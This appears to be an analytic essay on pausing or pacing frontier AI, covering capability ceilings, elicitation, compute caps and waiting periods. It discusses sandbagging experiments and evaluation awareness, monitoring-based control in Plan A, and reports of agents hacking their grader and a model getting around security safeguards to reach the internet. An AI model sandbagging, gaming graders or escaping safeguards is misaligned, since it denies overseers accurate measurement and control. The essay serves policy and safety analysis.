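A ceiling on scores does not limit research labor. The imaginary laboratory can run its model on every chip it has and repair faults as they appear. It can also replace the model with one that has the same score but needs less compute to run, and so run more copies on the same chips. A freeze on weights would forbid that replacement.

Capability can gradually rise in areas the tests do not measure. Suppose none of the regulator's tests takes longer than a day, and the laboratory trains its model to keep track of a plan for weeks, notice when an approach is failing and start again. The model's test scores barely change, but it begins to finish month-long research projects, the ability the hold was supposed to prevent.

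To catch this, the regulator needs tests that last a month. It can run a hundred of them at once, but each new version of the model still takes a month to test, even if it only repairs a fault.

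## Ceilings on elicited capability, 2023 to 2026

A ceiling on elicited capability limits the best result that skilled testers can get out of a model, whereas a benchmark score records what the model did in one setup. The testers may change the setup as often as they like and may even retrain a copy of the model, so a developer can't comply just by leaving its best memory features out of the test.

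In symbols, let S(w, m) be the score that a model with weights w gets on the tasks of concern when testers use method m. Then

elicited capability(w, B, t) = the highest S(w, m) over all methods m that cost at most B and that testers know at time t

A bigger budget B or a later date t only adds methods, so with the weights fixed, the value can rise but can't fall. Testers never try every method, so their best result is a lower bound on that value.

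### How testers bring out a capability

Testers usually ask for a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse requests. Otherwise a low score on a hacking test might show only that the model declined to hack. They split the tasks into a practice set and a held-out set. On the practice tasks they try different tools and instructions, read transcripts of the model's work, and fix failures that any determined user would fix, such as badly formatted commands. They may then fine-tune the model on worked examples of the skill, or use reinforcement learning if a program can grade the results. After that they let the model think for longer and make more attempts, until doing so stops raising the score. Their estimate is the score on the held-out tasks plus a margin for the methods they missed.

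That margin may have to be large. Two changes to memory settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 after its release. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the institute (AISI), a British government research body, found scaffolding to be a key factor in advancing the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. If each tenfold increase in compute added five points to a score, outside testers with only the public's level of compute would miss 20 points.

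A regulator also has to decide whose methods of eliciting capability to count. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, so a ceiling for open-weight models has to include fine-tuning. If a model's weights stay in a company's data center during a ban on post-training, a fine-tuned test version shows more capability than any legal user could get, though it still shows what someone who stole the weights could get.

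### Training that reveals hidden abilities

A model might also score below its ability because the model or its developer deliberately lowers the score, which testers call sandbagging. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two colleagues tested in artificial cases whether training would undo it. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored full performance. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others that had a different password, and reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations.

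*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used a stronger lock, which disrupts the model's internal processing unless the password is present. Better prompts still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a code-writing task.

In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team could not reliably identify the sandbagging models because they imitated weaker models too well. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but it also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging.

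That side effect is a false alarm for someone trying to catch a dishonest model. It is acceptable under a ceiling, because the law would apply to how capable the model is, not why its first score was low. One demonstration can hardly teach a model a new skill, but heavier training can, and then the testers have created the ability they meant to measure. Even a compute limit that sounds tiny is enough to change a model a good deal. If a regulator allowed testers 0.01% of the pretraining compute, they would have 10^22 FLOP for the imaginary laboratory's model, which is enough to train on 3.3 billion tokens and more than OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

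Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. If a model hiding a skill succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, then 1,000 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing a success to reward. Training on demonstrations avoids this problem, but someone has to be able to write them, which gets harder as models surpass human experts. In all three studies, researchers had also hidden the skills on purpose. If a model learned to hide its abilities on its own, the behavior might be harder to remove by training.

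### Models that consider they may be under test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) said that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own audits of the same model come closer to measuring the effect on behavior. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared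 with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the results, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better, try harder, or hold back.

Testers can check whether suspecting a test changes a model's performance by comparing runs in which the model mentions that it might be in a test with runs in which it doesn't. If it mentions this in 96% of runs, a series of 500 leaves only 20 for the second group. If the model succeeds about half the time, the standard error on those 20 is 11 percentage points, so a 15-point drop in performance could easily be mistaken for chance. Testers can instead make tasks look more like real work, or train the model on graded tasks until it shows what it can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats evaluation awareness and deliberate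 underperformance as a separate topic in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

These findings weaken tests of conduct more than tests of skill, because training can draw out a skill, but there is no equally direct way to draw out a disposition. Under a ceiling on capability, a low score without training-based elicitation is therefore weak evidence that a model is legal.

### Thresholds in company policies

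AI companies have set capability thresholds since 2023, and mostly use them to decide when to add protections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied security and deployment safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, and committed the company to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic planned to test whether models had reached a level at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. The 2024 revision lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

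OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 came closer to a true ceiling. It rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk, and OpenAI would stop developing any model that still rated critical after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024, with "critical capability levels" and tests planned for every sixfold increase in effective compute.

Over time the companies gave more weight to AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's 2025 revision set its "high" level for self-improvement at a gain over 2024 equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "critical" level was full automation of AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's 2025 version had one threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level remote researcher and a higher one for "dramatic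 acceleration", defined as two years of average 2018-to-2024 progress in one year. Anthropic put that average at a 35-fold rise in effective compute per year, so the higher threshold was a rise of 35^2, or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards lagged, and committed to publishing regular risk reports. So a company can now cross a threshold, report it, and continue training. The threshold definitions are still useful to anyone designing a hold, particularly those about research, because they measure AI by what happens when people use it.

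### Holding AI's effect on AI research

A government could in principle skip tests of individual skills and forbid AI that speeds up AI progress by more than a set factor. This rule would directly target the feedback loop that a hold is supposed to stop. It would also cover skills that benchmarks leave out, such as judging which experiment to run next, because those skills would affect the pace of progress.

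The best attempt to measure the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public can't check the whole case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

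The published case rests largely on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The estimates below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
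| Anthropic's models on its index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |

METR suggests that the 1.4 arose either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. A legal limit of 2 would fall inside nearly every range in the table, so neither Anthropic nor a government could prove whether the company was above or below the limit.

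The pace has causes other than AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old rate. A limit of 1.8 would then forbid models if the rule counted all acceleration, which puts the pace at 1.9, but allow the same models if it counted only the part that AI caused.

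Cheaper measures are worse. In July METR (2026) worked out what it would mean if Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half their time, and research output depends on coding and other work in the standard Cobb-Douglas form, then

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI helps with nothing else. Progress also speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because they still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Asking the researchers doesn't easily solve these problems. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

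Anthropic's position changed over the autumn. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but added that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had already passed "dramatic acceleration". On November 10 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

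The company's policy accepts either observed or expected acceleration as a basis, and the choice matters a great deal for a hold. A government that waits for observed acceleration needs months of new models to see it, and by then the models exist. Relying on expected acceleration lets the government act in time, but the forecast draws mostly on the company's private data. Such forecasts have been poor. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

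A deeper problem with fixing the effect itself is that it depends on the company as much as on the model. A model that doubles the pace of research at a laboratory with 100,000 chips may do little at one with 1,000. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI had automated some components. And if developers obey a hold and stop doing capabilities research, AI's effect on that research falls to roughly zero however strong the AI becomes. The measure can help people decide when to begin a hold and at what level. Once the hold is in force, they need to estimate what the AI could do for capabilities research if someone used it that way, which again requires elicitation.

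### Plan A: a ceiling that moves

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, has the United States and China raise a shared ceiling in steps and then stop. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, gives three reasons they don't stop at once. Arms control deals tend to collapse after a few years or decades. Each side might hide about 1.5% of its chips, which the AI Futures Project thinks could produce a dangerous military AI after somewhat more than ten years. And as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous system might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory, which inspectors couldn't find. The plan is therefore designed to use the agreement's lifetime well rather than to make it last forever.

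In the early 2030s the two countries train stronger systems in monitored data centers, raising the ceiling at the same time and rate. Most of this progress comes from growth in computing power, while the governments deliberately slow the improvement of algorithms. If each side can account for 98.5% of the other's chips, the open projects have about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden ones. A better training method helps both open and hidden projects, whereas more chips in open data centers help only the open ones.

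The countries pause in the mid-2030s at what the plan calls top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts. Safety at that level depends mainly on control, meaning precautions that should work even if the AIs are untrustworthy. Network connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor every action and report anything suspicious to people. Research teams also build deliberately misaligned AIs under tight restrictions to learn what they would try. Nobody expects these precautions to contain a superintelligence, which is partly why the countries stop there.

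During roughly ten years at that level, the plan expects billions of AIs to put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. Rodriguez and Cox, presenting an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that the AI population doubles once or twice a year. With one doubling a year, an alignment workforce of N gives

N × (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^9) = 1,023 × N researcher-years

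over the decade, so 20 billion researcher-years would require about 20 million AI researchers at the start. With two doublings a year, about 57,000 would be enough. Most of the work would come in the last year or two in either case, which is awkward if the agreement ends early.

The plan's modelers estimate a roughly 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040, and a roughly 10% chance that a secret project reaches the same level undetected. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors see a 5% to 20% chance of anything like Plan A happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if it does. He recommends the plan because he considers the alternatives worse.

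One critic doubts that the pause could hold, because millions of AIs at the level of top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years regardless of the rules. The planners reply that research on legal chips would be public and tightly regulated, and that a secret project would struggle to use legal AIs without the monitors noticing. This reply addresses the risk of an illegal laboratory better than the risk that the AIs would collectively become too capable to supervise. Another critic objects that fully open research would spread any algorithmic breakthrough to everyone. The planners' side answers that under secrecy both governments would have the breakthrough, and each could use it without the other knowing.

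### Breakout time: a ceiling that can fall

A proposal from September 2026 would permit only AI systems from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two or three years to reach grave danger, defined as AI that can fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack. Estimates of this time are poor, so the proposal aims for two or three years to leave a real figure that should still be at least one. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took a similar approach, aiming to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb so that others had time to notice and respond to a violation.

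This breakout time depends on how far the permitted systems are from danger and how fast a violator could close the gap:

breakout time = remaining progress / pace of progress

Suppose dangerous AI is three years away at the 2024 and 2025 pace of progress. If AI doubles that pace, as METR's estimate suggests, the breakout time is a year and a half. If AI multiplies the pace by 1.3 or 3, METR's low and high figures, the breakout time is 2.3 years or one year. Stronger AI both reduces the progress still needed and speeds it up, so progress is fastest near the end. A system that is harmless in itself may therefore be too close to a dangerous one to permit.

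Unlike Plan A's ceiling, this one can move down. If someone leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient, the authority might order companies to delete their best permitted model and go back to its predecessor. It could also cut the number of chips any organization may hold, since fewer chips mean slower progress. By the proposal's rough estimate, allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might be about as safe as allowing the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many.

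The proposal's author thinks full automation of AI research is only one or two years away at the current pace, and would start by destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leading ones. By those estimates, a violator starting from a downloaded model would need about 1.5 to 2.7 years to reach full automation. Deleting private models can't extend that time, so limits on chips would have to supply the rest of a three-year margin. Both measures would greatly reduce research labor, because deletion would remove the AI systems best at research and chip limits would leave the others less computing power.

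### Is it harder to stop later?

Plan A assumes that governments which can't or won't pause AI development now will do so when AI rivals the best experts. Dickens (2026) doubts this in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people will be worth an enormous amount of money, and companies will lobby hard to keep improving it. AI good enough to speed up safety work can also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because capability gains are easier to measure. If one person can then do the work of a team of PhDs, inspectors will find secret projects much harder to catch. A company that plans to use its lead for safety work at the last moment will have to accept a certain loss to avoid an uncertain disaster, and Dickens doesn't trust anyone to judge that choice soberly. He also expects so much social disruption by then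 that earlier plans may no longer fit.

Dickens himself raises the main counterargument, which is that the public already dislikes AI, and if it starts taking people's jobs, the demand for a pause may outweigh the money. He hopes it will, but would not wait for that to happen.

The other reply is Carlsmith's argument that if people will tolerate only a limited delay, it is best used once capable AIs can do the alignment research. Plan A tries to put this into practice. It also partly answers the point about secret projects, since the strongest AIs would run only in data centers where monitors can see what people use them for. It has no such answer for a model of similar strength whose weights are public, so much depends on how far open models lag behind. That lag is now well under a year.

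The two positions may also be closer in practice than they sound. Dickens notes that by the time governments are ready to act, stopping as soon as possible might mean stopping at human level. If the pace of progress really has doubled, as much development now happens during two years of negotiation as used to happen in four. That is a reason to start preparing the mechanisms for a pause early, whichever level people prefer.

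### The same weights, a year later

Suppose a regulator forbids any system that completes month-long tasks (20 working days) half the time. In January its testers fine-tune the imaginary laboratory's newest model, build the best scaffold they can, and get it to complete 12-day tasks half the time, so the model is legal. By December outside engineers have published a better scaffold and better ways to keep notes, and with these the same weights complete 24-day tasks half the time, which is over the limit. The testers made no mistake in January, because they measured the best result that anyone then knew how to get.

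The regulator could test again every few months and withdraw models that exceed the limit, but then safety researchers would lose their best AI model partway through their work. It could ban the new scaffold, but that would be hard to enforce. Or it could leave a margin at the start. If better scaffolds and context can make a fixed model up to three times as capable, as the June critic of data-center moratoriums guessed, then only models with a horizon below about seven days should pass the first test. The laboratory's existing model, which does day-long tasks, would pass easily, but its newest one would fail, so safety research would have to rely on weaker models for the whole hold.

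The laboratory can add a lot of research labor without exceeding the limit. It can repair its model, improve its scaffolds and run copies on every chip it has. Testing takes little compute. Attempting a hundred month-long tasks 20 times each takes 40,000 agent-workdays, not much more than the laboratory's agents spend on safety research in a day. Skilled testers are scarcer than compute, and they have to test each new version of the model.

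Capability creep depends on the budget B in the definition. If the regulator sets B at what one copy uses on one task, the laboratory can run ten times as many copies without breaking the rule, increasing its safety research from 30,000 agent-workdays to 300,000. But those copies can also make ten times as many attempts at a single task, and together they may do things that no single copy could do within the tested budget. If the regulator instead sets B at everything the laboratory can run, the test measures what the copies can do together, but every new chip raises the measured capability. A laboratory near the ceiling could then break the law just by putting more AI labor to work.

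## Limits on research compute and on using new models for research, August to November 2026

A government could also, without measuring capability, limit the chips a company uses for AI research or the models it may use for that research. A company that obeys such a rule takes longer to build stronger models, but the rule doesn't limit how strong they can eventually become.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

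The signatories did not say which quantity to slow, how fast is too fast or who would decide. Four months later, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". Leicht takes this to mean that society would choose how fast AI develops, going faster when it is comfortable with its security and slower when its institutions can't keep up.

### Fixed shares of a company's chips

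The AI Futures Project published its answer about a week after the letter. Under its main proposal, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, including training runs, experiments and the AI systems that do the research. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check these percentages.

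Because the safety work is published, the auditors don't have to tell it apart from capabilities research. A company that does capabilities research on the published share pays for all the chips while its competitors get the results for free, so it has little reason to try.

The drawback is that a company may keep its best code and methods out of safety experiments so that they don't leak, and safety research on outdated methods is less useful. The group would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough that it would do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities. Companies would publish all results, and all code except for approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would make sure that any capabilities progress was published. Once the arrangement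 produced safety research without much capabilities progress, the government would raise the minimum toward 25%. Even then, the group assumes in its forecasts that the published research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

In August the group preferred a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a threshold, such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach about 40% in 17 months. The group thought the United States acting alone might hold the risk to 40%, compared with 75% at full speed, and admitted that 40% was an enormous risk to allow. By December it had concluded that such assessments were the wrong way to slow AI for now, and it favored limits on research compute.

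### Research with nine-month-old models

Another of the August proposals would let companies train any model they liked, but only AI systems that had finished training at least nine months earlier could do AI research or assist with it. The models permitted for research would keep improving, nine months behind the frontier.

A nine-month-old model lags further behind the newest one when progress is faster. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months, as METR measured for 2019 to 2025, a nine-month-old model manages tasks 41% as long as the newest one does. If the doubling takes half that time, the figure is 17%. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, since it would slow research little if they are right.

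The group's model projects faster progress than under fixed shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones, where the group most wants the extra time. The rule also delays the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, so society would have longer to react.

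*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) compares this kind of lag with a limit on research compute and with a freeze, which would bar models above a fixed capability level from doing AI research. A freeze would restrict only the models used for research, so the models that research produces could keep getting stronger. Lifland and Dean rate compute limits as about equal to lags and freezes or slightly better. They would ideally combine a compute limit with a lag or freeze, because the limit slows research immediately while a lag or freeze has more long-term benefits.

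### Counting chip-hours

All these rules require someone to know what a company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that the obvious way to cheat on almost all of them is to do the forbidden work on chips that no auditor can see. An auditor checking that a company isn't using its newest model for research therefore has to account for all the company's chips, just as an auditor of compute shares does.

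In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) turned this into a plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company would log every job on its chips. For each research job, the log would record who ran it, on which chips, for how long, with what code and data, and which AI agents it started. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into capabilities research and everything else. It would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

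In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and another 2% for customer work whose results it later uses for training. Other customer work gets 19%, and research with little effect on capabilities gets 4%. The remaining compute is idle or runs monitors for misuse. If the company reduces capabilities research to 20%, the other customer work can grow to 51% and the research with little effect on capabilities to 11%.

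Deciding what counts as capabilities research is the hard part. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That covers experiments on algorithms and data, the production and filtering of training data, the training itself, and any internal use of AI that supports these. The weekly repairs that made the imaginary laboratory's model more honest and also slightly more capable would count toward the limit. The August plan would have let the laboratory make those repairs with its safety share, as long as it published them. The November definition makes it harder to pass off capabilities research as safety work, but it also makes useful alignment training compete with ordinary product development for the same few chips.

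Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of research compute and that there are many edge cases. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests a broader test, under which compute counts as research if the company controls it and the output benefits research in some way. The finance department's use of a model would not count, even if researchers use the same model, but a contract with an outside firm to generate training data would.

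In a longer version of the November plan, published under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies report perhaps every two weeks and describe about 30 of their non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute each uses. The reports would at first be part of the safety documents that California's SB 53 already requires, then move as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen think the basic method would fail once companies had a strong reason to cheat. They worry especially that companies could rent computing power elsewhere or do capabilities work under another name, neither of which requires an outright lie. With additional measures, they expect to limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%.

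### What a 15% cap would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI systems improving AI) by a year. They think the extra year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

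An economic model offers a rough check on that year. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that

pace of progress = productivity of the research model × (research share × total compute)^0.5

Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress by only 29%. A company that cuts its research share from 66% to 15% has 23% of its former research compute and progresses at 48% of its former pace. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating coding to beating top experts. The cap stretches this to about 27 months. Growth in total compute keeps the time from doubling.

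The estimated slowdown depends heavily on the exponent. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labor unchanged, the cap again cuts the pace to about half. But much of the labor now comes from AI systems, which run on the same capped chips. If labor fell as much as compute, the pace would fall to 23%.

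Tadepalli also gives a reason to prefer caps on compute. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips for experiments when they become more productive, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after accounting for those chips. If so, taking away chips would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

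However, a percentage cap allows more research as the company buys more chips. In Gan's scenario, a company's total compute doubles every six months. After a year, 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, so the company does nearly as much capabilities research as it did before the cap. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes capping the yearly amount of research compute instead, with a progressive tax just below the cap and a separate limit on single training runs. The authority could raise the cap gradually, or raise it for a company with a good safety case.

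### Waiting periods and postponed training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed a slower pace but did not want to halt training. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier company, limits coordinated among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement that included authoritarian governments.

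His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, undergo outside testing and admit evaluators. The legislation would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly stronger model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

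Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

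*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These limits would cap the level of capability, but the cap would be revised over time.

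Critics argued that these measures would gain very little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both assessed the proposals using the AI Futures Project's model.

| Measure | Delay to the automation of AI research | Delay to a later milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
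| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months, to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | | 126 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks, to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | | 37 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |

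The two analyses agree fairly well, but they share a model, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement to an AI model. He also thinks the shared model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

Gould and Bostock explain that a wait does so little because research continues with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. The pretraining delay does even less, because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and the run benefits from those improvements when it starts. The same objection applies to OpenAI's September delay, to the extent that only training stopped.

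In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström estimated the delay with simple arithmetic rather than a model. He supposed that AI escapes human control after six more generations of Anthropic's models and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait, which gives a total of 84 days. That total is more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate, because progress would not really stop. Häggström objects most to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait until its competitors do. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

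*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a milder version, in which one company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and products. It resumes if no other company follows. A company pausing alone can define capabilities research in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that fits every company.

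Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a problem with the strategy behind Anthropic's delays. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that others copy, and says this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. But a company that tries to stay ahead also pushes its competitors to speed up. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

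### Stored chips, methods and models

A slowdown can create an overhang, which is progress stored up for later. How large the overhang gets, and how quickly a company could release it, dep一end on what the rule still allows to grow.

If a rule delays only training runs, researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, and the first run after the delay uses them all at once. Lifland warns that this could cause sudden jumps in capability, and that China or others could steal the unused methods during the delay. For the same reason, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong proposal by annawang (2026), would restrict a company's internal use of a new model but not the training of the next one.

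A cap on capabilities compute slows the search for methods but leaves the company with many chips in other uses, which it could quickly switch back to capabilities research. In a securities filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", although it also warns that some leased infrastructure might not suit changed needs. A company that went from a 15% share back to 66% would immediately multiply its research compute by 4.4, and chips bought during the cap would increase it further.

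This overhang can become very large under a long international agreement. One critic of Plan A estimates that total compute under the plan would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, one that followed a breakdown of the agreement in 2033 would be about 25 times as fast. A reader objected that some experiments take a fixed amount of time however many chips a company has, so a year of progress could not shrink to a few days. The AI Futures Project accepts that stored compute is a serious danger, and in Plan A each side can destroy the other's chips if the deal fails.

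If a rule bars researchers from using models less than nine months old, they can switch to finished models up to nine months newer as soon as it ends. That could be a big step if progress is fast, but the gap doesn't grow with each year the rule lasts, as a stock of chips does. With a 14-day wait, the gap is at most two weeks.

Whether an overhang does harm depends on how the rule ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if developers can then catch up to where they would have been. It predicts that they would catch up only partway, because they learn from each large run how to do the next, and because stronger models bring in revenue, investment and staff that a slowed company would lack. The last point applies less to the August shares, under which companies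 would have to sell 70% of their compute and so would keep earning money for more chips.

An overhang also makes a rule harder to enforce while the rule is still in effect. As chips and methods improve, more organizations can afford to exceed the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. Slower AI progress might partly offset this by reducing demand for chips over several years and slowing their improvement, though today's shortage of compute makes that hard to predict.

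### Whether delay still pays

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He writes in his September essay that studying the alignment of those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can learn from them how such behavior arises. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if people spend it on alignment. By the estimates above, his own proposal would gain a few months.

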